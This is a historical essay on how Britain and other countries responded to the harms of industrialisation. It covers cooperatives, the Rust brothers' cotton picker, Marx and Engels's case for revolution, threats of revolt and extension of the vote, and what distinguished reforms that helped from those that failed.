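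The shop grew slowly for three years. At the end of 1847 it had 110 members and was taking £36 a week. Membership had risen fastest when trade was bad and food was expensive, which suggests that people found the shop useful when they were short of money. About ten years later the shop was taking £76,000 a year.

By 1900 Britain had over 1,400 cooperative retail societies, with about 1.7 million members and sales of £50 million a year, or £29 a member. Many paid a dividend of two shillings in the pound or more, so an average member got back about £3, perhaps two weeks' wages. Some of this was the members' own money, because some societies kept their prices high to pay a large dividend. For many families, the dividend was still the easiest way to save.

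The poorest benefited least. Some of Rochdale's first members could not use their own shop because they owed money to another grocer and were afraid to leave him. The shop sold only for cash, so it was no use to a family that needed credit to eat until payday.

### Creameries and village banks

Danish farmers came closest to what the cooperators had originally promised, because they owned the machine that processed their milk. The mechanical cream separator, which came into use around 1880, got more butter from milk than skimming by hand, but a steam-powered one needed the milk of hundreds of cows, and few farmers had more than a dozen or so. If a merchant had owned the only separator nearby, he could have paid them very little, since milk spoils quickly and they would have had nowhere else to take it. In 1882 farmers at Hjedding in western Denmark jointly opened a creamery and shared the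 profits according to how much milk each delivered. Within ten years Denmark had several hundred creameries like it.

In Germany, villagers formed cooperatives to borrow money. A farmer with one field was a bad risk for a city bank, but his neighbours knew whether he drank and whether he paid his debts. The villagers borrowed as a group, and every member was liable for the whole debt, so each had a strong reason to refuse loans to unreliable people.

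The economists Marvin Suesse and Nikolaus Wolf studied how these credit cooperatives spread through 236 counties of eastern Prussia between 1852 and 1913. The cooperatives appeared more often where grain prices were falling, and they seem to have helped farmers move from grain into other products. This is some of the best evidence that a cooperative could help people adapt to economic change, though the finding about what farmers produced is less secure than the one about where cooperatives appeared. Cooperatives spread more slowly where land was very unequally divided or people owned little, so in farming too, they had the most difficulty reaching the poorest people.

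### Why cooperatives rarely owned mills and mines

At the start, Rochdale's forty or so members could each put in threepence a week, a total of £26 a year. At that rate they would have needed more than 4,000 years to buy New Lanark for the £114,100 that Owen and his partners paid in 1813. A shop can start with £15 of oatmeal and butter and grow out of its profits, but a blast furnace has to be built whole before it can earn anything.

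Outside investors had little reason to supply the rest. Statistics Canada explains that a cooperative's shares cannot rise in value, because new members can always join and buy new ones. An investor who put in £10,000 would also have had only one vote, the same as a weaver with £1. Workers who put their savings into the firm that employed them risked losing their savings and their wages at once.

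Cooperators who let investors in could lose control. In 1854 some of the Rochdale pioneers founded a cotton mill that shared its profits between shareholders and workers. It needed a lot of capital, so it sold shares widely. In 1862 the new shareholders outvoted the founders and ended the workers' share of the profits.

Cooperative shops later set up their own factories to make goods such as boots, soap and biscuits, but the shops' customers owned these factories, and most of the workers were ordinary employees. A hand-loom weaver who joined a cooperative could make his wages go further, but if he lost his work to the power loom, he lost the dividend too, since he no longer had wages to spend.

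### The Rust brothers

A century after Owen, two American inventors tried to make machinery benefit the people it would displace. Matthews's *Rust and Boll* tells the story of John and Mack Rust, socialists from Texas who had picked cotton as boys. In 1931 they showed that their mechanical picker could harvest a bale of cotton in a day, which took a person about 15 days. Two years later it picked five bales in a day. Most cotton pickers in the South were sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop, and they had few other ways to earn a living.

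The brothers first offered control over marketing the machine to a sharecroppers' union, which could not afford to accept. They then considered leasing it only to planters who paid a minimum wage, employed no children and allowed unions, but dropped the idea because planters would have wanted a rival machine without conditions. In 1938 they set up a foundation that was supposed to own the patents and the company, spend the profits on retraining and relief for displaced workers, and pay nobody more than ten times the lowest wage.

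The company had no profits to spend. The picker broke down too often, John Rust kept redesigning it, and the company went bankrupt before it could produce the machine in quantity. International Harvester, a large manufacturer, unveiled its own picker in 1942 and began mass production in 1949. Rust recovered by licensing a new design to two other firms, which had made about 3,500 of his pickers by 1953. International Harvester had sold 8,857 of its own by then.

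The disaster the Rusts feared mostly did not happen, at least not through their machine. In the 1930s a federal programme paid planters to grow less cotton, and many took the chance to dismiss their tenants. Then wartime factories drew workers out of the fields. Pay for picking 100 pounds of cotton in Mississippi rose from 57 cents in 1940 to $2.80 in 1948. International Harvester calculated that a machine was worth buying once pay passed about $2.50, so planters mechanised largely because the pickers were already leaving. In Louisiana, people picked the whole crop by hand in 1948 and almost none of it by 1972.

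Matthews concludes that a company with good intentions has to succeed commercially before it can help anyone, and compares the Rusts with the founders of the AI company Anthropic. But commercial success might not have been enough. Even if the foundation had received all the profit from the 3,500 Rust pickers, planters who bought the other 8,857 machines would have contributed nothing to the people those machines replaced. John Rust seems to have understood this. He had asked state and federal governments to help introduce the picker and use part of the profits for social insurance, and in 1936 he told a reporter that cooperatives and his own planned foundation were "mere drops in the bucket".

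## The case for revolution: Marx, Engels and the threat of revolt

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels also thought cooperatives were too small to matter. In *The Communist Manifesto*, they respected Robert Owen as a critic of industrial society but dismissed model communities like his as experiments "necessarily doomed to failure". They thought machine-breakers had picked the wrong target, because the problem was who owned the machines. They wanted workers to take political power and bring the machines into public ownership.

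Engels was the son of a German manufacturer who part-owned a cotton firm in Manchester, and he had studied the city's slums in the early 1840s. Marx was a philosopher turned journalist. They wrote the *Manifesto* for the Communist League, a small secret association of mostly German workers. A London press printed the 23-page pamphlet at the end of February 1848, just as a revolution was overthrowing the French king.

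### The argument

Marx and Engels's case has four steps:

1. Competition forces owners to keep mechanising, because an owner who stops will soon be undersold.
2. Mechanisation weakens workers. A machine needs little skill, so its owner can easily replace whoever minds it, and wages fall towards the least a worker can live on. Ruined craftsmen and shopkeepers then join the competition for jobs.
3. Reforms cannot last under private ownership. Workers win now and then, "but only for a time".
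4. So the working class must take power.

Marx and Engels also thought industry was making the revolution possible. Factories brought workers together, railways connected them across the country, and repeated slumps would convince them that the system could not go on. Marx and Engels called the workers' victory inevitable.

The first step is largely right, as the spread of the power loom shows. The second describes the hand-loom weavers well. But even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion also assumes that whoever takes power in the workers' name will use it for their benefit. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin did not believe this. In 1873 he warned that the "so-called people's state" would be a despotism run by a small new aristocracy of supposed experts (quoted in Magness and Makovi, 2023, *The Mainstreaming of Marx*). Engels had answered this kind of criticism a year earlier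 by saying that the state would fall of itself once capital was gone. He gave no good reason to expect this, and communist states later became the kind of despotism Bakunin had predicted.

### The ten measures

Marx and Engels expected a workers' government to take over capital gradually. They listed ten measures that would suit most advanced countries, and Parliament later adopted several of them without a revolution.

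| Measure in the *Manifesto* | Did Britain adopt it without revolution? |
|---|---|
| 1. Abolish private property in land and spend all rents on public purposes | No |
| 2. A heavy progressive income tax | Yes, in the twentieth century |
| 3. Abolish inheritance | No, but from 1894 large estates paid a higher rate of tax |
| 4. Confiscate the property of emigrants and rebels | No |
| 5. Give a state bank a monopoly of credit | Partly: the state bought the Bank of England in 1946, but most banks stayed private |
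| 6. Put communication and transport under the state | Mostly, for a time: telegraphs from 1870, railways from 1948 |
| 7. Extend state-owned industry and improve land under a common plan | Partly, for a time: coal from 1947, and later steel |
| 8. Oblige everyone to work, and set up industrial armies | Only in wartime |
| 9. Combine farming with manufacturing and gradually end the distinction between town and country | No |
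| 10. Free public schools, and an end to children's factory labour "in its present form" | Yes: most elementary schooling was free from 1891, and Parliament voted to end the half-time system in 1918 |

Only the income tax and free schooling were adopted more or less in full and kept. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) report in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Many people who were not communists also wanted free schools, so their introduction is weak evidence for the programme as a whole. Parliament never adopted the measures that would have done most to end private property. In an 1872 preface to the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, Marx and Engels admitted that they would now word the list very differently.

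### Reforms that lasted

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 counts against the claim that reforms cannot last. In the *Manifesto*, Marx and Engels attributed it to workers exploiting divisions among the propertied classes. Marx later praised it much more warmly in his 1864 address to the International Working Men's Association, a federation of workers' groups, calling it "the victory of a principle" and describing its great physical and moral benefits to factory workers. His main work, *Capital* (1867), relies heavily on the factory inspectors' reports. In it he praised the inspectors' competence and impartiality, and wrote that one of them, Leonard Horner, had done the English working class undying service.

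Marx was praising officials of a state that he and Engels had called a committee for managing the affairs of the bourgeoisie, their name for the class that owned industry. Parliament never went back to the old hours, and it shortened the textile week again in 1874.

The *Manifesto* had warned that faster machinery, as well as longer hours, would increase toil, and owners did speed up their machines when hours fell. A defender of Marx could argue that owners took back part of what they had lost. This supports the weaker claim that a reform needs continual enforcement and correction while owners control the machines. The inspectors' careers support that claim too, but it is a reason to appoint more inspectors, not to revolt. In 1872 Marx said in Amsterdam that workers in countries such as England and America might reach their goal by peaceful means.

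### The forecasts

The *Manifesto*'s forecast on wages was reasonable when Marx and Engels made it, because on Robert Allen's figures wages had lagged far behind output for decades. Anyone who projected that trend forward would have expected workers to gain very little from further growth. But real wages in Britain rose by well over half between 1850 and 1900.

Marx and Engels also predicted that pauperism would grow faster than population and wealth. In England and Wales, the share of people on poor relief on a given day fell from more than 5% around 1850 to under 3% in 1900. It fell partly because officials refused relief to people who needed it, but wages were rising, so it is unlikely that poverty was increasing.

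Marx and Engels also expected the gap between rich and poor to widen, and this prediction held up for longer. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). By these estimates, it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Other historians have disputed these figures, and the data for the period are poor.

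Marx and Engels were less successful at predicting where revolution would come. In 1848 they looked mainly to Germany, where they expected a middle-class revolution to lead straight into a workers' one. Revolutions did break out across Europe that year, but the army crushed the workers of Paris in June, and the old rulers soon recovered power in the German states. In an 1882 preface, they noted that the *Manifesto* had left Russia out of its survey of opposition parties, and they now called Russia the vanguard of revolutionary action in Europe. They thought Russian peasants' common ownership of land might lead directly to communism if a Russian revolution set off a workers' revolution in the West.

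Marx and Engels's theory implied that revolution would come first where industry was most advanced, but close to the opposite happened. The Russian revolution came in 1917, when about four-fifths of Russians still lived in the countryside, and no lasting workers' revolution followed in the West. China, Vietnam and Cuba were also mainly agricultural when communists took power there. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were industrial, but they became communist under Soviet pressure after the Second World War.

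### Did Engels do more harm than good?

Engels disliked business, but he worked for his family's Manchester firm for almost twenty years, largely to support Marx. In *Beware Systemic Change*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) used this as a warning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their time and money. In a dialogue in the essay, a character called Bob presents Engels as an early effective altruist who identified the most influential thinker of his age, paid for his work, and helped bring about revolutions in a dozen countries. Bob says the net result was "global mass murder without any lasting positive change".

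Bob argues more generally that there are many more ways to break a system than to improve it, so one Engels can cancel out the good done by hundreds of modest reformers. He adds that intelligent, well-meaning people, including Bernard Shaw and H. G. Wells, admired the Soviet Union. After reading comments, Alexander added a note saying he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of the essay. He still worried about the problem but did not think the argument was necessarily decisive.

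The famines of 1932–33 in the Soviet Union and 1959–61 in China killed tens of millions of people, and both followed campaigns that forced peasants into collective farms. It is hard to say how many of those people would have lived if Engels had not supported Marx financially. Marx and Engels wrote the *Manifesto* before Engels began sending money from Manchester, so it did not depend on his salary, though *Capital* probably did.

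Dictatorship in Russia had other causes. The tsars had ruled as autocrats for centuries, and the First World War had wrecked the economy and discredited the monarchy before Lenin's Bolsheviks took power. Italy and Germany fell to dictators who hated Marxism, though fear of communism helped them win support. But a different Russian dictator might well have left the peasants their farms. Marx's followers therefore bear more responsibility for collectivisation than for the absence of democracy.

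Bob's claim that there was no lasting benefit is too strong, because the Social Democrats in Germany and Sweden took much of their early programme from Marx. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, workers' protests led by the Swedish party in November 1918 persuaded frightened Conservatives to accept full democracy, and large-scale redistribution began soon afterwards. But these parties succeeded through elections and legislation, and they might have existed without Marx. Ferdinand Lassalle, who founded German social democracy, rejected Marx's revolutionary theories and wanted the state to fund workers' cooperatives. Crediting Engels with Swedish pensions would therefore be as unfair as blaming him for every death under Mao.

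Nobody can calculate Engels's net effect, but revolution on the *Manifesto*'s terms is clearly not robustly beneficial. It concentrates power on the assumption that the new rulers will give it up, and Bakunin explained within Engels's lifetime what would happen if they did not.

### How much Marx's fame owed to 1917

Magness and Makovi argue that Marx was a fairly minor figure in universities until the Bolsheviks took power. In eleven academic journals, they counted 198 mentions of Marx before 1917, compared with 407 of the philosopher Herbert Spencer and 805 of Adam Smith. Economists had mostly rejected Marx's theory that the value of goods comes from the labour needed to make them.

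To estimate how often Marx would have been mentioned without the revolution, Magness and Makovi used a method called synthetic control. They took Google's counts of how often authors' names appear in printed books and built a "synthetic Marx" from a list of 227 authors, weighting each author so that the combination matched Marx's mentions before 1917 as closely as possible. For example, the best match might be 60% of Lassalle's mentions plus 40% of those of another socialist, Karl Rodbertus. If Lassalle later gets 10 mentions per million words and Rodbertus gets 5, the synthetic Marx gets 8. If the real Marx gets 24, the method attributes the other 16 to the revolution.

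In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Measuring Marx*, Magness and Makovi report that references to Marx tripled in the decade after the Russian Revolution. Between 1917 and 1932, references to him rose well above their synthetic control estimate of how often he would have been mentioned without it.

The historian Joseph Francis disagreed, arguing in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?* (2024) that Marx was already well known in the decade before 1917, that no combination of other authors could stand in for him, and that counting names measures fame rather than influence. Magness and Makovi replied in *In Defense of Synthetic Karl Marx* that Francis had misunderstood their findings. Francis still considered the method unsuitable in *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka* (2025). Magness and Makovi reported in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic* (2025) that their results survived further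 tests.

The extra tests do not answer the objection about fame. A newspaper reader who learned Marx's name in 1918 because of Lenin was not necessarily influenced by Marx's ideas. The method also cannot easily separate the Russian revolution from other events that may have drawn attention to Marx, such as the German revolution of 1918. Still, the founding of a huge state that published and promoted his works very probably made him much more famous.

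This finding does little to clear Engels. Magness and Makovi accept that Marx influenced radical movements before 1917, and Lenin belonged to one of them. They attribute the Bolsheviks' victory largely to military events, luck and their opponents' mistakes. On that account, Marx's ideas probably affected how the Bolsheviks used power more than whether they gained it.

### Why rulers might give away votes

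Revolutionaries can also change a country without taking power, if they frighten its rulers into making concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson used this idea to explain why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a small elite rules a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but sometimes a war or a slump gives them the chance. The elite can then offer them money or the vote, but the poor know that payments will stop once the danger has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, calls this a commitment problem. Giving the poor the vote solves it, because they can then set taxes themselves in calm years too.

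The model can be reduced to a comparison of yearly incomes. Let *y* be a poor person's income without help, *T* the largest payment the elite can make, *q* the chance in any year that the poor can revolt, and *β* how much a pound next year is worth compared with a pound now. Averaged over time, with later years counting for less, the offers are worth:

Payments only when there is a threat = *y* + *T* × [1 − *β*(1 − *q*)]

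The vote = *y* + *T*

Suppose *y* is £20, *T* is £10, *β* is 0.9, and a revolution would bring each poor person the equivalent of £25 a year.

| Chance of a threat in any year | Payments under threat | The vote | Revolution | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £21.90 | £30 | £25 | Gives the vote |
| 60% | £26.40 | £30 | £25 | Pays and keeps power |

Surprisingly, a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote. Workers who can threaten a revolution in most years can rely on the elite to keep paying them, while workers who rarely get the chance have to insist on something permanent, such as the vote.

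The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that any revolution the poor attempt succeeds, that the elite cannot use troops to stop it, and that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, only two years after a revolution had won it for them.

British politicians talked about reform in these terms. Introducing his reform bill in 1831, the prime minister, Earl Grey, said that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the Second Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Some explain the act instead as an attempt by the Conservative leader, Benjamin Disraeli, to win over new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the act added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where Conservatives were strongest, and that the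 Conservatives lost the next election.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck tested the theory on the Reform Act of 1832. In March 1831 Grey's bill passed the House of Commons by one vote, 302 to 301. He then called an election that was in effect a referendum on reform, with Whigs and Radicals in favour and nearly all Tories against. The Swing riots had broken out since the previous election, and most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland. Some voters had therefore seen burning haystacks and broken threshing machines close to home, while others had only read about them.

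Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats that reformers won. They allowed for earlier election results, the local economy and how far a rich patron controlled the seat. Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Across England, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They describe this as about half of the rise, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths.

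Riots may have been more common in places that were turning towards reform for some other reason. Aidt and Franck therefore used each town's travelling distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, near where the riots started before spreading along the roads. This distance helps predict how many riots a town saw, and should not otherwise have changed its politics between the two elections. This method gives a much larger effect, about 2.5 points for each riot. That is hard to take literally, because the 9.4 riots near the average constituency would have raised the reformers' share by about 24 points, far more than it actually rose. Distance from Sevenoaks may also reflect other differences between the south-east and the rest of England, although Aidt and Franck allowed for links to London and types of farming.

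Their checks are more convincing. The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Even the lower estimate therefore suggests that seeing unrest first-hand helped reformers win seats.

Aidt and Franck treat the election as only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and they are sure that Parliament would have been reformed eventually, "but not in 1832". The riots also cannot explain why Grey wanted reform in the first place. But *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a broader summary of research by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats also led to early reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

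The labourers who had taken the risks got nothing from the Reform Act, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. Aidt and Franck argue that voters wanted to satisfy the middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. This differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, in which giving the vote to only part of the population is useless unless it makes the poor a majority of voters.

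### Chartism and Bismarck's insurance

Chartism was the largest British workers' movement of the nineteenth century. Its People's Charter of 1838 demanded votes for all men, secret ballots, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. The Chartists' second petition, in 1842, had more than three million signatures. The Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners.

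Chartism was frightening at times. In November 1839 several thousand armed Chartists marched into Newport in Wales, and soldiers killed about twenty of them. In April 1848, as revolution spread in Europe, the government enrolled more than 80,000 special constables in London before a mass meeting on Kennington Common. The meeting was peaceful, and the movement soon declined.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not explain this failure well, because here the threat of revolt did not win people the vote. The most likely reason is that the 1832 Act had already done what Grey wanted. Middle-class men who might have led a revolution now had the vote, and many of them volunteered as constables in 1848. The government could also move troops by railway. When Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote in the 1850s, most MPs saw no need, since the danger had passed. By 1918 Parliament had adopted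 all six of the Charter's points except annual elections, but many of the men who signed the petitions had died by then.

German workers had the vote but little power, because the elected parliament could not choose the government. They also had the strongest socialist party in Europe. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, tried to suppress the party with an 1878 law that banned socialist meetings and newspapers. He then offered workers insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. A historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote describes Bismarck's main aim as avoiding revolution "through timely social reform".

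This fits their prediction that rulers who face a constant threat will pay people instead of sharing power. But the payments were modest. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for their own sickness insurance, and the old-age pension started at 70, an age most never reached. The government spent much more on redistribution in the 1920s, after defeat in war and the threat of revolution had brought full democracy.

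Even this limited insurance was a real improvement for workers, and unlike the Chartists, they won a concession within a few years of frightening their rulers. But the insurance did not win them over to Bismarck. The Social Democrats' vote rose from about half a million in 1877 to more than 1.4 million in 1890, the year in which parliament let the ban on their meetings lapse and Bismarck lost his job.

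## What separates the interventions that helped from those that failed or did harm

Factory inspectors, sewers and cooperative shops all left many people better off, although they have little in common. The table compares them with responses that failed or did harm, and includes Russia as the most important case of revolution. The third column gives the date of the first response that changed many lives, for better or worse, and shows in brackets how many years after the harm became visible that response came.

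| Response | Harm first visible | First response with a large effect | Size and direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Worst side effect | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acts | 1784, fever in a cotton mill | 1833 (49) | Children's total working hours fell, perhaps by 30% | Good for hours, disputed for numbers of children | Poor families lost wages | Yes |
| Waterworks and sewers | 1831, cholera | 1852 in London (21), about 1870 in most towns (39) | Perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 fewer deaths a year by 1900 | Good for direction, disputed for size | Sewage in London's drinking water | Only at great cost |
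| Cooperative shops | 1820, a chemist's exposure of adulterated food | 1844 (24) | About £3 a year back for each of 1.7 million members by 1900 | Good for membership, weak for net savings | Little help for the poorest | Yes, members could leave |
| Breaking threshing machines | 1816, riots over lost winter work | 1830 (14) | About ten years with few machines in many districts | Fair | 19 executions, 505 people transported | The machines came back, but the dead did not |
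| New Poor Law | 1790s, rising cost of relief | 1834 (about 40) | Less relief for the poor, without the promised gains | Good | Families in workhouses | In law, yes |
| Revolution | 1840s, poverty in factory towns | 1917 in Russia (about 70) | Tens of millions of deaths from famine in Russia and China | Strong for the deaths, weak for how far Marx and Engels caused them | Dictatorship | Not for about 70 years in Russia |

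The longest delays occurred even though people already knew of the harm. In 1784, after the fever at a mill in Radcliffe, doctors recommended shorter hours for children, and Lancashire magistrates resolved to stop apprenticing paupers to mills that worked them at night. Parliament took another 49 years to appoint inspectors. Farm labourers and shoppers responded sooner, partly because they could act without Parliament. The length of a delay also depends on the starting date. For example, Manchester doctors set up a board of health to fight fever in 1796, 35 years before cholera reached Britain.

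Some economists would not count the factory acts among the successes. DBx (2024), in *Quotation of the Day*, a post on a free-market blog, quotes the economic historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who argue that child labour peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law in 1847. DBx sees a typical pattern in which growing prosperity makes people unwilling to tolerate what they had long accepted, and they change it themselves. Prosperity surely helped, but the dates are doubtful. Inspectors were prosecuting mill owners under the 1833 Act long before 1847, and You and Tertzakian's corrected census suggests that about as many children worked in textiles in 1851 as in 1835. The case for the acts also rests mainly on working hours, which the argument about numbers doesn't address.

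### A narrow and visible target

The factory acts began with children in textile mills, whom an inspector could see and count. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing during the Second World War, thought reform should generally work this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his case for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers pick a definite problem, such as disease or unemployment, change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. If they change many institutions at once, they can't tell which change caused which result.

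At New Harmony, Owen changed property, work, schooling and government all at once. When the village failed, a critic could blame common ownership and a supporter could blame the shortage of farmers, and the result didn't show who was right. The factory inspectors, by contrast, could trace a failure to a particular clause, such as the one that let mills stagger their shifts, and ask Parliament to change it.

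Popper also argued that nobody can plan a society from a long-range forecast, because what people know affects how society develops, and nobody can predict what people will discover. Ricardo's forecast failed in roughly this way, as scientists had not yet worked out the concept of energy.

Popper wanted politics to reduce suffering before it tried to increase happiness, partly because people agree more easily about misery. He also thought it wrong to treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of a later one. This counts against both forced collectivisation and telling hand-loom weavers that their ruin would make cloth cheaper for their grandchildren. He thought the state had to protect the economically weak from the economically strong, so he did not favour leaving industry alone.

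But a narrow target isn't enough, because it makes mistakes easier to find without ensuring that anyone looks for them. Threshing machines were a very narrow and visible target, and the attacks on them ended in executions and penal transportation. The 1802 factory act was narrower than the 1833 Act and achieved very little.

### Inspection and published figures

The acts of 1802 and 1833 both tried to protect children in mills, but only the second had paid inspectors. According to EBSCO's *Factory Act*, the national government appointed the 1833 inspectors to limit local influence over them. The economist Howard Marvel, quoted in Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*, dates "the beginning of economic regulation as we know it" to this combination of a welfare aim and central enforcement.

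In public health, the registrars' records of deaths were just as useful to Snow and Farr. The New Poor Law also had a central commission, travelling officials and annual reports full of statistics, but its officials mainly counted how much parishes spent and how many people received relief. If a hungry family stayed away because they dreaded the workhouse, both figures fell and the policy appeared to be working. A town could not improve its death figures by making sick people afraid to ask for help.

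Cooperative shops had no government inspectors and didn't need them, because members received regular accounts and could judge the flour for themselves. In each success, somebody measured the harm itself, or something close to it, and somebody with the power to change course saw the results. State inspection is one way to arrange this.

### Reversibility

In 1795 Parliament could easily have restricted power looms but had little reason to. By 1833 everyone could see what the looms did to weavers, but mill owners had already installed them in huge numbers. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Early on, people don't know enough about a technology's effects to justify controlling it. By the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that this early ignorance is hard to avoid, because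 many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting was the answer. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people often cite the dilemma and seldom engage with what he proposed to do about it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and choose those with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of putting a mistake right. If they couldn't estimate that cost, they should prefer whatever needed the least money up front, so that they would lose less if they were wrong. He gave four warning signs of an inflexible technology:

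- It takes a long time to build.
- It comes in large units.
- It needs a lot of capital.
- It depends on specialised infrastructure.

Collingridge found these signs in nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle. Bazalgette's London sewers, built from 1859 to 1875, also had all four, but they saved many lives. Chapman's lower estimate implies that by 1900 public works were preventing about 1.2 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, a town of 50,000 that waited ten years for a more flexible scheme would have had about 600 more deaths.

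The sewers were hard to reverse, but they succeeded because the main decision was very unlikely to be wrong. A crowded town needs to get rid of its excrement almost regardless of what happens to trade, wages or technology. It was less certain where the sewers should empty, but that could be corrected more cheaply. The Lambeth Company moved its intake upriver without anyone digging up London's drains. So Collingridge's advice applies best to the least certain parts of a plan.

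Reversible policies can also fail. Parliament could lift the ban on exporting machinery at any time, and the ban still achieved little in 60 years. A law is also hard to reverse if the people it hurts lack the influence to get it repealed. Parliament could have repealed the New Poor Law, but the ratepayers who saved money had no reason to ask for repeal, and few of the people who went hungry had a vote. Parliament abolished the last of the poor law in 1948.

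### Relying on a theory

The New Poor Law depended on a theory about how relief affected work, wages and rents that later evidence does not support. Revolution depended on Engels's belief that the state would fall away once capital was abolished. The case for limiting nine-year-olds to eight hours a day in a mill relied only on the observation that long days exhaust children.

The sanitary reformers did more good than anybody else, even though their reforms were based on a disputed theory of disease that turned out to be wrong. Their measures helped where the correct theory would also have supported them, as with emptying cesspools, and did serious harm where it would not have, as with flushing sewage into the Thames.

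Before acting on a theory, reformers can ask what its best-informed opponents would do, and act most confidently where both sides support the same action. Chadwick could have done this in 1849, when Snow first published his argument that contaminated water spread cholera, though Snow was then a little-known doctor with weak evidence. This check helps only if reformers listen to critics before their views are widely accepted.

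Freedom from theory doesn't guarantee success either. A labourer needed no economics to see that a threshing machine was doing his winter work.

### Votes and powerful allies

Most workers had no vote when Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers, made machine-breaking a capital crime and cut poor relief, whereas cooperative members could vote on how their shop was run. This contrast suggests that reforms may work when the people they affect have a say.

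Mill children are a counterexample, because Parliament eventually protected them even though they never had a vote. A vote could also do harm when only some of those affected had one. Ratepayers used theirs to delay sewers that their poorer neighbours needed more. The Keynes Fund, which supported research on these investments, notes that towns within the same national framework responded differently, depending on local money and political will.

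Powerful allies help explain why some reforms passed, though their support doesn't make a policy more likely to be good. Landowners were glad to restrict working hours in mills, large mills may have welcomed rules that hurt small ones, and MPs funded sewers after the smell of the Thames reached Parliament. But landowners and ratepayers also supported the New Poor Law, and manufacturers supported the ban on exporting machines. The founders of the Rochdale shop had no powerful allies.

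Popper's Marxist critics thought this was the main weakness of piecemeal reform. In *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, Cornforth (1968) argued that reform is unlike engineering because it is a settlement between classes, and how far it goes depends on how much pressure each side can apply. He gave the example of British housing, which he wrote that politicians agreed to subsidise provided that lenders still received their interest in full. Cornforth supported such reforms, but objected to a policy of allowing only those that left profits safe, because the owners of capital would keep their power.

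The factory acts came slowly and left gaps. Adult workers campaigned for decades before they got a ten-hour law, silk manufacturers won an exemption, and children kept working half-time because mills and families wanted their labour. Parliament still limited hours, although the economist Nassau Senior had warned that this would wipe out profits. Settlements could therefore go further than employers expected, and some shifted power as well as money, as when Parliament extended the vote in stages in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

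*Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) describes Popper's approach as conservative and anti-revolutionary. The Internet Encyclopedia's account is more mixed, since Popper also supported a minimum income for everyone. But his method relies on voters to remove governments whose policies fail, and before 1867 most British workers could not vote. The hand-loom weavers lived through a long series of mistakes and could not make anyone learn from them.

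Collingridge's account has a similar gap. He thought good decisions required several groups to share power, each with a veto, but Genus and Stirling point out that he doesn't explain how to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them real influence. Vetoes are also risky. A veto might have saved the weavers from the worst policies, but ratepayers had something close to a veto over sewers, and people died while the ratepayers held up construction.

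### What a few cases can show

None of these six explanations separates all the successes from all the failures. Perhaps some combination does, but six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways and the table has only six cases, so anyone who looks at the results first can find a combination that fits. Measuring the harm and being able to change course seems the most promising, but it is only a hypothesis that fits this history.

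A few cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for establishing them. Sewers helped even though they were hard to reverse, which refutes the claim that only reversible reforms help. The Poor Law shows that official statistics are not enough to keep policymakers honest. The small number of cases also doesn't weaken the evidence within each one. Snow's comparison covered tens of thousands of houses, and Aidt and colleagues followed spending and deaths in many towns over several decades. We can be much more confident that clean water saved lives than about why Parliament handled water better than poverty.

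Successes are also easier to find in the records. Several hundred cooperative societies had opened in Britain by the early 1830s, and most had closed before Rochdale's shop opened. The well-kept registers that show children's hours come from two unusually well-run businesses. Someone who studied only Rochdale and Quarry Bank would think both cooperation and regulation were easier than they were. The records also contain no results for policies that nobody tried, such as compensation for croppers. Including failures in the table corrects some of this bias, but a reformer who copied Rochdale's rules in 1844 should still have expected a high chance of failure.

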